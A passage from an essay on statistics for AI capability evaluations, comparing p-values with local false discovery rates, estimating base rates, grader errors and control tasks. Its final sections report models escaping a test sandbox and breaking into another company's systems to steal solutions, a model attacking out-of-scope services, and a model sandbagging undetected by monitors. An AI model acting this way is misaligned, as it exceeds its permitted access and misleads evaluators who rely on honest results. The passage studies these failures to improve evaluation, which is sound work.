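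The reply is sound within limits. Berger and Sellke assume that the null hypothesis starts with a probability of at least one half, and they ask who would be convinced by a test that started it at 10%. That is a fair complaint about an investigator who picks a low prior in order to reject the null. It is much weaker where a low π0 is an estimate, like the 22% for the HER2 group, or where evaluators have chosen capabilities because they expect a model to have them. But the reply is a defense of the p-value only against bad estimates of the base rate, and it gives no reason to prefer the p-value to a good estimate.

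The dispute also looks different for one-sided tests, and most capability tests are one-sided. In *Reconciling Bayesian and Frequentist Evidence in the One-Sided Testing Problem*, Casella and Roger Berger (1987) tested the null hypothesis that an effect is at most zero. They considered symmetric prior distributions in which larger effects are never more likely than smaller ones, and found that for many common kinds of data, the lowest possible probability of the null hypothesis is exactly the p-value. James Berger, Sellke's co-author, largely agrees. Berger (2003) says that the disagreement arises mainly for precise null hypotheses and that the two numbers would often be similar for one-sided ones.

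This result does not fit capability tests neatly. The p-value is only the lowest probability in the range, reached in the limit where effects spread out indefinitely in both directions, and success rates cannot fall below zero. Casella and Berger's explanation of the gap still applies, however. They show that concentrating the null hypothesis on its boundary favours it as much as possible, and the running example does this by assuming a 10% success rate for every absent capability. Lowering that rate to 5% reduced the LFDR for ten successes from 78% to 3%, close to the p-value, so p-values may be less misleading in batteries where models almost never succeed at tasks without the capability being tested.

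Hwang and Pemantle reach a similar division by a different method. They treat the p-value as an estimate of the truth value, as Bickel does, and ask whether some other estimate is at least as good for every possible effect size and better for some. Such an estimate exists for two-sided tests but not for the one-sided tests they study. The result holds for squared error and nearly all other proper penalties. The one-sided p-value can still be a poor estimate in a particular battery, because an estimate that is poor at one base rate can meet this standard by being good at another. Wang (2004) describes earlier work on one exception, which showed that the usual p-value for Poisson counts is inappropriate as evidence when the possible parameter values are restricted, and that a modified version is needed.

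### Capability tests with 10 and 50 attempts

Bickel's tests were two-sided, with continuous statistics and an effect size estimated from each result. We can repeat his comparison for one-sided capability tests by calculating the expected errors directly from the binomial formula. The table shows the results for success rates of 10% when a capability is absent and 30% when it is present. The calculation assumes that the evaluator knows both rates but may be wrong about how many capabilities are present.

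| Number reported | 10 attempts, 10% present | 10 attempts, 50% present | 10 attempts, 90% present | 50 attempts, 10% present | 50 attempts, 50% present | 50 attempts, 90% present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p-value | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| LFDR assuming 10% present | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| LFDR assuming 50% present | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
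| LFDR assuming 90% present | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.12 |

With ten attempts, the results resemble Bickel's for the weaker effect. The p-value is much less accurate than a correct LFDR when few capabilities are present, but when 90% are present, it is more accurate than an LFDR calculated with a base rate of 10% or 50%. When only 10% are present, it is also more accurate than an LFDR calculated with a base rate of 90%, so overestimating the base rate can make the LFDR worse than the p-value even when most capabilities are absent.

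A rough guess at the base rate does far less harm with 50 attempts than with ten. An LFDR that assumes an even split is closer than the p-value at the first two base rates and about as close at the third. An LFDR that assumes only 10% of the capabilities are present has a smaller error than the p-value until 78% are actually present, compared with 35% for ten attempts. This advantage doesn't depend on knowing the 30% success rate. If the evaluator keeps the 10% assumption but uses each capability's observed success rate, the p-value is closer only when more than 87% are present.

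These averages cover every capability in the battery, and most of the p-value's error comes from the unflagged ones. A capability with five successes in 50 has a p-value of 57%, but it is almost certainly absent unless nearly every capability in the battery is present. Readers of a safety report mostly care about the flagged capabilities, and the p-value does better on those. Among capabilities with at least 10 successes in 50, it is closer to the truth than an LFDR that assumes 10% of the battery is present when the real share is above about 32%, and closer than an LFDR that assumes half is present when the real share is above about 68%. When 90% of the battery is present, the average errors among the flagged capabilities are 0.05 for the p-value, 0.21 for the first LFDR and 0.08 for the second.

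Bickel's summary does not cover cases where between 10% and 50% of the null hypotheses are false. If 30% of the capabilities are present and each gets 50 attempts, the p-value has an average error of 0.44 over the whole battery, while the three LFDRs in the table have errors between 0.15 and 0.24. With ten attempts, the p-value's error is 0.42, against 0.39 for an LFDR that assumes 10% present, 0.37 for one that assumes 50%, and 0.60 for one that assumes 90%. An LFDR based on a moderate guess is therefore the better choice in this range. With few attempts, however, the gain is small, and a bad guess can make the LFDR less accurate than the p-value.

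Bickel (2020), in *Interval estimation, point estimation, and null hypothesis significance testing*, later proposed a compromise for such cases. He objects to an abrupt switch between reporting a p-value when the null hypothesis is known to be implausible and reporting an LFDR otherwise. His calibrated two-sided p-value is

calibrated p-value = (1 − LFDR) × p + 2 × LFDR

When the LFDR is very small, this is close to the ordinary p-value, and when the LFDR is much larger than p, it is about twice the LFDR. One of his versions estimates the LFDR from a lower bound that needs only the p-value and π0. It turns a two-sided p-value of 2.45% into about 3% if 1% of null hypotheses are true, 8% if 10% are, and 42% if half are. The doubling suits two-sided tests, but it makes the result a poor estimate of the probability that a capability is absent. When π0 is 90%, the formula gives a value above 1.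 An evaluator with a base rate for this formula could report the LFDR itself.

The version of "Small-scale inference" in the *International Statistical Review* (2014) is more favourable to the LFDR than the preprint. In its abstract, Bickel concludes that LFDR estimates with a floor on π0, the share of null hypotheses that are true, "might replace p-values and confidence intervals more generally", but also reports that they did not perform better when few null hypotheses were true. That may be the usual case in AI evaluations, because a new model may have most of the capabilities that its predecessor nearly had. A floor of 50% or 90% on the share of absent capabilities would rule out this possibility before the evaluator had seen any results.

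Bickel's comparison also assumes that each hypothesis is drawn at random from a large population with a stable share of true nulls. Genes nearly meet this assumption because a genome exists independently of any study. A battery of evaluations is not drawn from such a population, and its base rate can change with every model and every revision of the tests. The errors are calculated the same way for capabilities as for proteins, but an evaluator cannot use a base rate from genomics and has to find evidence for one elsewhere.

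## Finding a base rate for a small battery

A battery's own results give some evidence about the base rate. If nearly all the p-values are tiny, most of the capabilities are probably present, and if the p-values range widely, many are probably absent. With thousands of tests, an evaluator can use this evidence to estimate π0, the share of capabilities that are absent, fairly precisely. With 10 to 200 tests, the estimate can be far off, so the evaluator also needs evidence from outside the battery.

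### Counting high p-values

Madras and colleagues estimated their false share by doubling the proportion of p-values above 0.5. The same reasoning works for any cutoff λ. If the p-values of absent capabilities are evenly spread, a fraction 1 − λ of them lies above it, and present capabilities rarely produce p-values that high. Jiang and Doerge (2008), in *Estimating the Proportion of True Null Hypotheses for Multiple Comparisons*, describe the estimate that follows from this, which the statistician John Storey proposed:

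estimate of π0 = (number of p-values above λ) / ((1 − λ) × m)

The battery of eight from the earlier sections had 15, 13, 12, 11, 10, 9, 6 and 4 successes in 50 attempts. Only the last has a p-value above 0.5, so a cutoff of 0.5 gives 1 / (0.5 × 8), or 25%. A cutoff of 0.7 gives 42% and a cutoff of 0.8 gives zero. A higher cutoff reduces bias by excluding more of the capabilities that are present, but it leaves fewer p-values to count.

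Jiang and Doerge average the estimate over a range of cutoffs. In their simulations of 1,000 tests with a true π0 of 50%, four of the five methods they compared came within two percentage points of that value, on average. The fifth, the most cautious, gave 72%.

Success counts cause a further problem, even in a large battery. Suppose each p-value is calculated from 50 attempts, assuming that an absent capability succeeds 10% of the time. If that assumption is right, an absent capability has a p-value above 0.5 in 62% of cases, rather than 50%, because counts are coarse. If absent capabilities actually succeed only 5% of the time, the figure is 96%. In a battery where half the capabilities are absent, a cutoff of λ = 0.5 would therefore give an average estimate of the absent share of 62% in the first case and 96% in the second. Dividing by 0.62 instead of 1 − λ corrects the first error, but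 the right divisor depends on the true success rate, which the evaluator has only assumed.

### Maximum likelihood and limits on π0

Maximum likelihood discards less information because it uses each count in full. It is also less sensitive to the success rate assumed for absent capabilities, since a capability with two successes in 50 attempts looks absent whether that rate is 5% or 10%.

The table gives the approximate standard deviation of each estimate, in percentage points. It assumes that half of all such capabilities are absent and that the evaluator knows the success rates (10% and 30%). The "perfect tests" column gives the error that would remain if every test showed with certainty whether the capability was present.

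| Capabilities in the battery | Perfect tests | Maximum likelihood, 50 attempts each | Maximum likelihood, 10 attempts each | High p-values, 50 attempts each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 | 17 | 24 | 24 |
| 20 | 11 | 12 | 17 | 17 |
| 50 | 7 | 7 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| 200 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Even perfect tests would leave a large error in an estimate of π0 from a small battery. The π0 in the LFDR formula describes capabilities of this kind in general, and a battery of ten is a small sample of them. The proportion in the battery can differ widely from π0, just as ten tosses of a fair coin often give seven heads. With 50 attempts per capability, the maximum likelihood estimate is already almost as accurate as it would be with perfect tests, so further attempts would hardly improve it.

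With the success rate of present capabilities fixed at 30%, the most likely π0 for the battery of eight was 33%. The usual 95% likelihood range runs from about 6% to 72%, which excludes the 90% that is common in genomics but leaves most other values possible.

A floor on π0, like those in Bickel's protein analysis, can determine the estimate by itself. In the battery of eight, a floor of 50% gives an estimate of 50%, and a floor of 90% gives 90%, because the maximum likelihood estimate without a floor is below 50%. Adding a ceiling makes the estimate jump abruptly when the evaluator has data on only one capability. If π0 can be anything from 20% to 80%, ten successes in 50 favour presence, so the maximum likelihood estimate is 20% and the LFDR is 9%. Nine successes slightly favour absence, so the estimate is 80% and the LFDR is 86%. One success should not change the LFDR that much, so it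 is better to calculate it at both ends of the range, which for ten successes gives 9% and 61%.

### Simulations with few tests

In *Control procedures and estimators of the false discovery rate and their application*, Brinster, Köttgen and colleagues (2018) examined how methods built for genome-wide studies perform on small sets of tests. They simulated sets of 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 1,000 independent tests, with a true π0 of 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% and real effects averaging 1 or 2.5 standard deviations. They repeated each setting 100 times and estimated π0 with Storey's method and Korbinian Strimmer's.

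With few tests, both estimates varied widely and were often biased. The bias essentially disappeared only with the stronger effect and more than 32 tests. With the weaker effect, the estimates of π0 were too high on average even in larger sets. This happens because an effect of one standard deviation produces a two-sided p-value above 0.5 about a third of the time. With 0.5 as the cutoff, a true π0 of 25% would therefore give an average estimate of 74%. An AI evaluator who gives each capability only a few attempts would have the same problem.

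Storey's software also returned an error whenever its estimate of π0 was close to zero, which happened when all the p-values were small. Brinster and colleagues had to adjust the range of cutoffs until the software ran without the error. This problem is rare in genomics, but it could be common in a battery where the model has most of the capabilities.

They also tried the methods on real kidney-function data. They picked 57 genetic regions from one group of studies and tested them again in a second group. All 57 were significant under Storey's method, including the only one whose effect had changed direction between the two groups. They recommend methods that limit the family-wise error rate for testing a few specific hypotheses. That is reasonable if false flags are the main worry, but these methods don't estimate how many capabilities are present.

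Yang, Li and Bickel (2013), in *Empirical Bayes estimation of posterior probabilities of enrichment*, compared five estimators of the LFDR itself. Each test checked whether a category of genes contained an unusual number of genes that respond to some treatment. They simulated 2, 4, 8, 32 and 100 categories, with 20 data sets per setting. The two estimators that fitted a smooth curve to a histogram of the results, as Efron's software does, had the largest biases at every number of categories. Doubling the rank, the cautious method that gave 100% for the weakest flag in the battery of eight, did best for 2 to 32 categories when π0 was unknown, and maximum likelihood did best for 100.

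In all of these simulations, though, at least half the null hypotheses were true, which favors a cautious estimator. Padilla and Bickel found that doubling the rank can greatly overstate the LFDR when many nulls are false. The advice to double the rank for small sets is therefore sound when the model probably lacks most of the capabilities being tested, but not when it may have most of them.

Yang and colleagues also analysed 82 gene categories from breast cancer cells. For two of them, the maximum likelihood estimate of the LFDR was 100% when all real effects were assumed to have the same size, and almost 0% when two sizes were allowed. An evaluator who assumes the same success rate for every capability that is present should also try allowing two rates, and treat any flag whose LFDR changes this much as unresolved.

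### A lower bound that needs no prior

An evaluator can learn something about the number of capabilities present without estimating π0. *Estimating the Proportion of False Null Hypotheses* (Meinshausen and Rice, 2006) presents a method for this, developed for a survey that monitors thousands of stars for brief dips in brightness caused by small objects beyond Neptune passing in front of them. The astronomers mainly wanted to know how many of some 100 billion tests a year detected real events, rather than which ones.

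If every capability were absent, about a fraction t of the p-values would lie at or below t. Chance might raise that fraction somewhat, but it is possible to calculate a margin that chance exceeds at most 5% of the time, for all values of t at once. Any excess over t plus the margin must come from present capabilities. With F(t) for the observed fraction of p-values at or below t, the lower bound on the share present is

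lower bound = largest value, over all t, of (F(t) − t − margin) / (1 − t)

With 95% confidence, the true share in the battery is at least this large. The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, but it doesn't require a prior or an assumed success rate for capabilities that are present. Coarse counts only make the lower bound more conservative.

One possible margin is the square root of log(2/0.05)/(2m) for every t, which is 0.48 for eight tests. The largest excess is at t = 0.058, where six of the eight p-values lie at or below t. The bound is (0.75 − 0.058 − 0.48) / 0.942, or 22.5%. That is 1.8 of the eight capabilities, so at least two are present. Another possible margin is 19 times t, which is larger than the first for moderate p-values and smaller for tiny ones. It gives a bound of 2.5 capabilities, so at least three are present. An evaluator has to choose between the margins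 before seeing the results. The second margin gives a bound above zero exactly when Benjamini–Hochberg at 5% raises at least one flag.

Two or three out of eight is a conservative lower bound for a battery with five flags, and the bound remains conservative in larger batteries. If 50 of 100 capabilities are present and each gets 50 attempts, the two margins typically give lower bounds of about 34 and 37.

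No comparable upper bound exists without further assumptions. Patra and Sen (2012), in *Estimation of a Two-component Mixture Model with Applications to Multiple Testing*, show why. Some present capabilities may produce exactly the results that absent ones would, and the data can't separate the two groups. If present capabilities succeeded on 12% of attempts and absent ones on 10%, then by Patra and Sen's formula, about a third of the present capabilities would be indistinguishable from absent ones after 50 attempts each, however many capabilities the evaluator tested. Any claim that at most six of eight capabilities are present therefore relies on an assumption about how well a present capability would do.

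### Whether to pool cyber, biology and autonomy tests

All these estimates treat the battery as one group. Abbas-Aghababazadeh, Alvo and Bickel (2018), in *Estimating the local false discovery rate via a bootstrap solution*, call the set of hypotheses used to make such an estimate its reference class, and they call the difficulty of choosing that set the reference class problem. An AI evaluator faces this problem when deciding whether a flag in biology should share a base rate with flags in cybersecurity.

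*Simultaneous Inference* (Efron, 2008) gives an example from brain scans of six dyslexic children and six others, with a test at each of 15,443 locations. A single analysis with a 10% false discovery rate flagged 189 locations in the front half of the brain and nine in the back. Separate analyses of the two halves flagged 281 in the front and none in the back. Pooling the halves had hidden results in the front and produced doubtful ones in the back.

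He also proves a simple relation between the two kinds of analysis. For capabilities with a given score,

LFDR within a domain = pooled LFDR × (the domain's share of absent capabilities with that score) / (the domain's share of all capabilities with that score)

Suppose a battery has 20 cybersecurity capabilities, of which 18 are present, and 20 in biology, of which two are present. Half of the 40 are absent, so ten successes in 50 give a pooled LFDR of 28%. Biology accounts for 90% of the absent capabilities with that score but only 33% of all capabilities with it. The LFDR in biology is therefore 28% × 90/33, or about 78% with unrounded figures. In cybersecurity it is 4%. Efron describes the danger of pooling as getting "a good estimate of the wrong quantity". The pooled figure is right on average, but it is far too low for each biology flag and far too high for each cybersecurity flag.

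Splitting the battery also leaves fewer tests in each part. He considers fully separate analyses too ambitious for classes of fewer than a few hundred. That standard applies to methods that estimate the whole distribution of scores from the data. An evaluator who fixes the success rates and estimates only π0 can use smaller classes. With 50 attempts per capability, 20 capabilities in each of two domains and base rates near 50%, pooling the domains gives a smaller error than separate estimates only when the two base rates differ by less than about 17 percentage points.

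Abbas-Aghababazadeh and colleagues use the data to choose a reference class for each hypothesis. Their method tries classes of different widths around the hypothesis, estimates the bias and variance of the LFDR for each width by resampling, and keeps the width with the smallest total error. In a study of heart disease with 394,839 genetic variants, where the classes grouped variants by how common they are, the method flagged 160 variants and the pooled analysis flagged 44. The comparison does not show which list was more accurate. In simulations with 300,000 tests, the adaptive method had the smaller error when the base rate depended on the grouping variable. When it did not, the adaptive method's mean squared error was between 1.8 and 4.3 times that of pooling. A battery of 40 has too few results for this method, so the evaluator should choose the classes beforehand, on substantive grounds.

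Efron also allows partial pooling, in which results from other classes count for less. If each cybersecurity capability counts a quarter as much as one in biology, the estimated share present in biology is (2 + 0.25 × 18) / (20 + 0.25 × 20), or 26%. This is between the 10% estimated from biology alone and the 50% from full pooling, but is still too high here. Partial pooling makes more sense when a domain has only three or four tests.

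Results can differ between classes even when the base rates are the same. In Efron's brain data, all the results around one part of the brain were shifted upward, including those near the middle of the range. When he estimated a separate null distribution for that region, none of its locations was significant. Similarly, a lenient grader in one domain would raise every score there and make the capabilities look more common than they are.

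### Earlier models, other benchmarks and experts

The most obvious outside source for a base rate is the previous model's results on the same battery. That rate can be badly out of date, though, as the jump from one to ten of 22 targets between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra suggests. If the share of capabilities present rose as much, from 5% to 45%, the LFDR for ten successes in 50 would fall from 89% to 32%.

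The earlier results are more useful when applied to each capability separately than when combined into an overall base rate. Suppose the previous model had 30 of 100 capabilities, and the new one has lost 2% of those and gained 25% of the other 70. The overall base rate is then 47%, and ten successes give an LFDR of 31%. But for a capability that the previous model lacked, the base rate is 25% and the same ten successes give an LFDR of 54%. For one that it had, the base rate is 98% and the LFDR is below 1%. Splitting the battery by the previous verdicts therefore distinguishes doubtful flags from reliable ones far better than an overall rate does, provided that those verdicts were right. The share gained is the uncertain part, and an evaluator can estimate it from the gains between earlier pairs of models.

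Public benchmarks help to judge how much has changed. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. It assumes that a model's score follows an S-shaped curve as a function of the model's capability minus the benchmark's difficulty. The curve is steeper for benchmarks whose tasks are similar in difficulty. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year on this scale. If the share of capabilities present followed the same kind of curve, a base rate of 30% would rise within a year to 43% with a slope of 1 and to 79% with a slope of 4. The data end in late 2025, and progress since then may have been faster.

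*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed a public leaderboard from July 2026. Among the 96 model configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks, every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average rank correlation of 0.79. A single factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared, and release date explained about half of the variation in that factor. A model's average score on the other benchmarks explained 77% of the variation in results on a held-out benchmark of professional or agentic work, compared with 46% for release timing and scale alone.

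These correlations are a reason not to reuse an old base rate. If benchmarks rise together, a model that is clearly better overall has probably gained many of the capabilities in the battery at once, which would make the old π0 too high. The correlations also suggest that general benchmark scores predict the size of the change better than the time between releases does.

But two domains can be strongly correlated and still have different base rates, just as two exams can rank students identically even if almost everyone passes one and almost everyone fails the other. It is therefore safer to carry over the change in the base rate between models than the base rate itself. Suppose the share of cybersecurity capabilities present rose from 40% in the previous model to 70% in the new one, which multiplies the odds by 3.5. If the previous model had 5% of the biology capabilities, the same multiplier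 gives about 16% for the new one. This assumes equally steep curves in both domains, and developers' priorities can make that assumption false. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their general capability predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on a visual one, while the opposite held for some Gemini models.

The argument is weaker for tests of how a model behaves than for tests of what it can do. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Capability benchmarks on different subjects, such as knowledge and reasoning, often correlated as strongly as those on the same subject. Safety benchmarks on the same subject often correlated weakly, and some pairs on refusal or bias had correlations near or below zero. An evaluator should therefore not use a rise in hacking skill to predict deceptive behaviour.

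Desai and colleagues also found that a benchmark's format, such as multiple choice or free answers graded by another model, was a better predictor than its subject of which other benchmarks it correlated with. So format may matter as much as subject when an evaluator defines reference classes. But all three studies used public benchmarks, and a battery of dangerous-capability evaluations might behave differently.

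Expert judgement can help where data are missing, especially for new tests that no earlier model has taken. The experts should give their estimates before they see any results, since otherwise the same evidence counts twice. The evaluator must also decide how much weight to give those estimates. If the experts expect 60% of capabilities to be present and their opinion counts as much as ten tested capabilities, it contributes six present out of ten. The battery of eight suggests about 5.4 present out of eight, so together they give 11.4 out of 18, or 63%. The weight of ten is a guess, but past forecasts can show whether it is too high.

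### Reporting a range

With this much uncertainty, a report should give a range for π0 and show what changes across that range. The next table does this for the battery of eight, where Benjamini–Hochberg flagged five capabilities. The last column gives the expected share of the eight capabilities that are absent, given their results.

| Assumed π0 | Real flags expected, out of 5 | Chance that the weakest flag is false | Present capabilities expected among the unflagged 3 | Share of the battery expected to be absent |
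|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.9 | 4% | 1.0 | 26% |
| 30% | 4.8 | 14% | 0.6 | 32% |
| 50% | 4.6 | 28% | 0.4 | 37% |
| 70% | 4.3 | 48% | 0.2 | 44% |
| 90% | 3.5 | 78% | 0.1 | 56% |

The expected number of real flags hardly depends on π0 here, staying between 4.2 and 5.0 over the whole likelihood range for π0, from 6% to 72%. But the weakest flag's chance of being false runs from 2% to 50% over the same range. An evaluator could therefore state with some confidence that at least four of the five flags are probably real, while describing the weakest, the capability with ten successes, as unresolved.

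The last column is also a check on the assumed π0. A value well below the assumed π0, as in the bottom row, suggests that the assumption is too high, and a value above it suggests that the assumption is too low. The two match at about 33%, which is the maximum likelihood estimate of π0.

Evidence from earlier models or experts can narrow the range of base rates, but the evaluator should set the range before seeing the new results and name its sources. If the battery has several reference classes, each needs its own range. The lower bound from Meinshausen and Rice should appear beside the table, because a reader who rejects every assumed base rate can still accept that at least two or three of the eight capabilities are present, depending on the margin chosen in advance.

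## Checking graders, hidden ability and correlated results

The p-value and the LFDR both assume that every recorded success is real and that every failure reflects the limits of the model's ability. The p-value accounts only for chance. The LFDR uses the same counts and the same assumed success rate for absent capabilities, so errors in either can distort it even if the base rate is correct.

### False successes

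Many evaluations use a second language model to grade the answers. Suppose the grader wrongly passes 5% of failed attempts and never rejects a real success. A model that lacks a capability but truly succeeds on 10% of attempts will then appear to succeed on 14.5% (10% plus 5% of the other 90%). The chance of recording at least 10 successes in 50 attempts rises from 2.45% to 18%. In the battery with 10 of 100 capabilities present, the expected number of false flags rises from about two to about 16, and the share of flags that are false rises from 19% to 62%.

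An evaluator who doesn't know about the grader's errors would still report an LFDR of 78% for exactly ten successes in that battery, when the correct figure is 98%. If half the capabilities are present, the evaluator would report 28%, when the correct figure is 84%. The second mistake is worse because the evaluator would report that a capability is probably present when it is probably absent.

Leaked answers can distort the results even more. Suppose the 50 attempts are at 50 different questions, and the model saw the answers to five of them in training. It then needs only five successes on the other 45 questions to reach the cutoff, which happens 47% of the time if the capability is absent.

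Models can also cheat. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. During an internal cybersecurity evaluation, models escaped their isolated test environment, broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and obtained test solutions. Stolen solutions make a score worthless, but the break-in was strong evidence of hacking ability. Evaluators should therefore remove such successes from the count and report the cheating separately.

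OpenAI later built a test for this kind of cheating. It used very hard hacking problems, in which a model proves success by retrieving a secret string, and OpenAI planted a second string in a service outside the assigned target. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on such a service in 55.4% of runs. GPT-6 Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem in 1.3% of runs. If one in five of Sol's attacks had succeeded, an automatic checker that accepted either string would have recorded a success rate of at least 11%, on problems where a model without the capability should almost never succeed.

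### Efron's empirical null

Geneticists have a similar problem when null results don't follow the distribution that theory predicts. Efron instead estimates the distribution of null results from the data, which gives an *empirical null*. He converts each p-value into a z-value, which follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 if the null hypothesis is true and the test's assumptions hold. He plots all the z-values and assumes that most of those near the middle come from true null hypotheses. He then fits a bell curve to this central peak and uses it in the LFDR formula in place of the theoretical null distribution.

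In *Large-Scale Simultaneous Hypothesis Testing*, Efron applied this to 444 tests of whether six HIV drugs cause mutations at 74 sites in the virus. The central peak had a mean of −0.35 and a standard deviation of 1.20. The smoothed data implied 6.37 results in one narrow range around −3. The theoretical null predicted 0.62 results there, giving an LFDR of about 10%, while the empirical null predicted 3.90, giving an LFDR of 61%. Overall, switching to the empirical null reduced the number of results with an LFDR below 10% from 53 to 35.

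The change can be much larger. In a comparison of two types of inherited breast cancer, Efron found that Benjamini–Hochberg at 10% selected 107 of 3,226 genes with the theoretical null and none with the empirical one. In a study of HIV patients, where the central peak was narrower than the theoretical null, switching to the empirical null raised the number from 22 to 180.

Efron gives four reasons why a theoretical null can fail. The mathematical assumptions may be wrong, unmeasured influences may spread the results out, the measurements behind a single test may be correlated, and the tests may be correlated with one another. A lenient grader is one such unmeasured influence. He points out that reshuffling the data cannot reveal these influences, and for the same reason an evaluator can't discover false successes by resampling the recorded scores.

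### Why a small battery cannot supply one

Efron intends the method for more than 100 tests, with real effects in at most 10% of them. Even with many tests, estimating the null makes the LFDR estimate two or three times as uncertain near the values that matter. In his simulation of 1,500 tests, one result had a true LFDR of 12%. The standard error of the estimate's logarithm was 0.08 with the theoretical null and 0.25 with the empirical one. Standard errors shrink roughly with the square root of the number of tests, so with 100 tests the standard error for the empirical null would be about 0.97. Estimates one standard error below and above the true value would then be about 5% and 32%.

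The 10% limit is a more serious obstacle for AI evaluations. Efron calculates that if 30% of the effects are real, they can make the central peak up to 22% wider even when the theoretical null is exactly right. Evaluators using the empirical null would then mistake some real capabilities for background noise. If most capabilities in a battery are present, they might make up most of the central peak.

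One of Efron's examples, with 230 peaks from a protein analysis of heart patients, is closer in size to an AI battery. Six peaks had an LFDR below 20% with the theoretical null, but only one did with the empirical null. With so few results, it is hard to be confident in either list.

### Control tasks

AI evaluators can create tests where the null hypothesis is certainly true, which geneticists usually cannot do. A *control task* looks like a real task but is impossible for the model, for example because the evaluator has repaired the software flaw the model would need to exploit. Any recorded success on such a task is false, so the evaluator can measure the rate of false successes directly, without a large battery of tests or any assumption about how many capabilities are present.

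If controls show that the grader marks 5% of failures as successes, the evaluator recalculates the exact binomial test with a null rate of 14.5% instead of 10%. A cutoff of 13 successes in 50 attempts then gives a false-flag rate of 2.3%, close to the original 2.45%. The test flags 90% of capabilities with a true success rate of 30%, compared with 96% when the grader was perfect and the cutoff was 10.

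The evaluator needs many control attempts, though. Five false successes in 100 attempts are compatible with a true rate of about 10%, the one-sided 95% upper bound. At that rate, a model without the capability would appear to succeed 19% of the time and would get at least 10 successes in half of all batteries. With 20 false successes in 400 attempts, the bound falls to about 7%. Pooling controls across capabilities makes such numbers practical, provided that the grader is about equally lenient for all of them. Efron notes that null cases need not all have the same distribution, as long as their average is right. A correct average is enough for the expected number of false flags across a domain, but a capability with an unusually lenient grader needs its own controls.

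Controls must also lead the model to give plausible wrong answers. If the model gives up immediately, even a careless grader will mark the attempt as a failure, and the measured error rate will be too low. Impossible tasks have no answers to leak, so they can't show whether the model has seen leaked answers to the real tasks. To check for leaks, the evaluator needs fresh versions of the real tasks, with changed details and new solutions.

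### Checking a model grader against people

Evaluators often defend a model grader by reporting its agreement with human graders. A common measure is Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The grader in the running example, which passes 5% of failures, has a kappa of 0.79 on a capability with a 10% success rate. Researchers usually call that "substantial agreement", but the same grader raised the false-flag rate to 18%.

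Arawjo found the same problem in simulations that compared groups of graded answers. For pass-or-fail grades, a kappa of 0.81 could still come with a false-positive rate of about 37%, instead of the intended 5%. With rating scales, the risk of false positives was often highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90. Agreement measures can miss errors that all point in one direction, and such errors create false differences between groups.

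Arawjo also gives an example with real data from 860 student essays on four topics. Six language models graded the essays, and their average score had a kappa of 0.66 with human ratings of a random sample. In a test on the raw model scores, the difference between topics had a p-value of 0.0002. Trained people had rated all the essays, and a test on their ratings gave a p-value of 0.47.

The correction that Arawjo recommends is *prediction-powered inference*. In its simplest form, people grade a random sample of the answers, and

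corrected average = model grader's average over all answers + average of (human grade − model grade) in the sample

Suppose the model grader passes 10 of 50 attempts. People regrade 30 of the 50, chosen at random, and pass four of them, while the model grader had passed six of the same 30. The average difference is −2/30, so the corrected success rate is 20% − 6.7%, or 13.3%. The method also includes the uncertainty of this difference in the final interval, which subtracting the estimated bias alone would not do. In the essay example, the corrected p-value was 0.31. Across 300 random selections of essays for people to grade, the corrected test found a difference 5% of the time.

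Arawjo sets a minimum of 15 human grades per group and recommends at least 30. The sample must be random, nobody may use it to improve the grader, and the human grades must be reliable. If the grader matches every human grade, the software treats it as faultless, even though 30 agreements out of 30 are compatible with an error rate of up to 9.5%, almost twice the rate in the running example.

The method saves the most work when there are many more model grades than human ones. By Arawjo's formula, if the squared correlation between human and model grades is 0.4, combining 30 human grades with model grades for all 50 attempts is about as informative as 36 human grades. An evaluator with only 50 attempts per capability may as well grade the remaining 20 by hand. If that is too much work for the whole battery, evaluators should at least read every success for each flagged capability, which means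 only ten transcripts for the weakest flags. This only finds false successes, so they should also read a random sample of the failures.

### Abilities that the test does not show

Recorded failures can be misleading too. CSIS notes that a model's performance varies substantially with its prompts, tools, scaffold and available time, and with its user's skill. Hardy and colleagues measured how closely the rankings of the same models agreed under two scaffolds. The estimates ranged from 0.15 to 0.85 across benchmarks, where 1 is complete agreement. Changing the scaffold could also change which tasks a model solved without improving its overall score, so a capability that seems absent with one scaffold may appear with another.

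A model may also fail on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. In the GPT-6 Astra system card of September 2026, OpenAI reports that the model, when instructed to, could underperform in evaluations without being detected, even by monitors designed to catch sandbagging. Deliberate failure is hard to distinguish from a lack of ability based on a model's actions alone. A model's written reasoning can help, but Astra's contained less incriminating evidence than its predecessor's. OpenAI's finding shows that Astra can hide an ability when asked, but not how often it would do so unasked.

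Models also often recognise that they are being tested. Apollo Research, which examined Astra for OpenAI, found that at the highest reasoning effort the model's output mentioned being tested in 50.6% of samples. Apollo therefore considered the low rates of misbehaviour weak evidence about the model's alignment. Recognising a test does not prove that a model is holding back, though it would have to recognise the test before it could hold back deliberately.

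More attempts make this problem worse. Suppose a model could succeed 30% of the time but succeeds only 5% of the time in the evaluation because of poor prompting or sandbagging. The table uses the cutoffs given earlier for ruling out a 30% success rate.

| Attempts | Rule out at | Chance of wrongly ruling the capability out |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 successes | 60% |
| 20 | 2 or fewer | 92% |
| 50 | 9 or fewer | over 99.9% |

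Extra attempts give a more precise estimate of the 5% rate, but that is the wrong quantity to estimate. Likewise, 299 failures in a row establish a success rate below 1% only for the prompts, tools and motivation the model had in the test.

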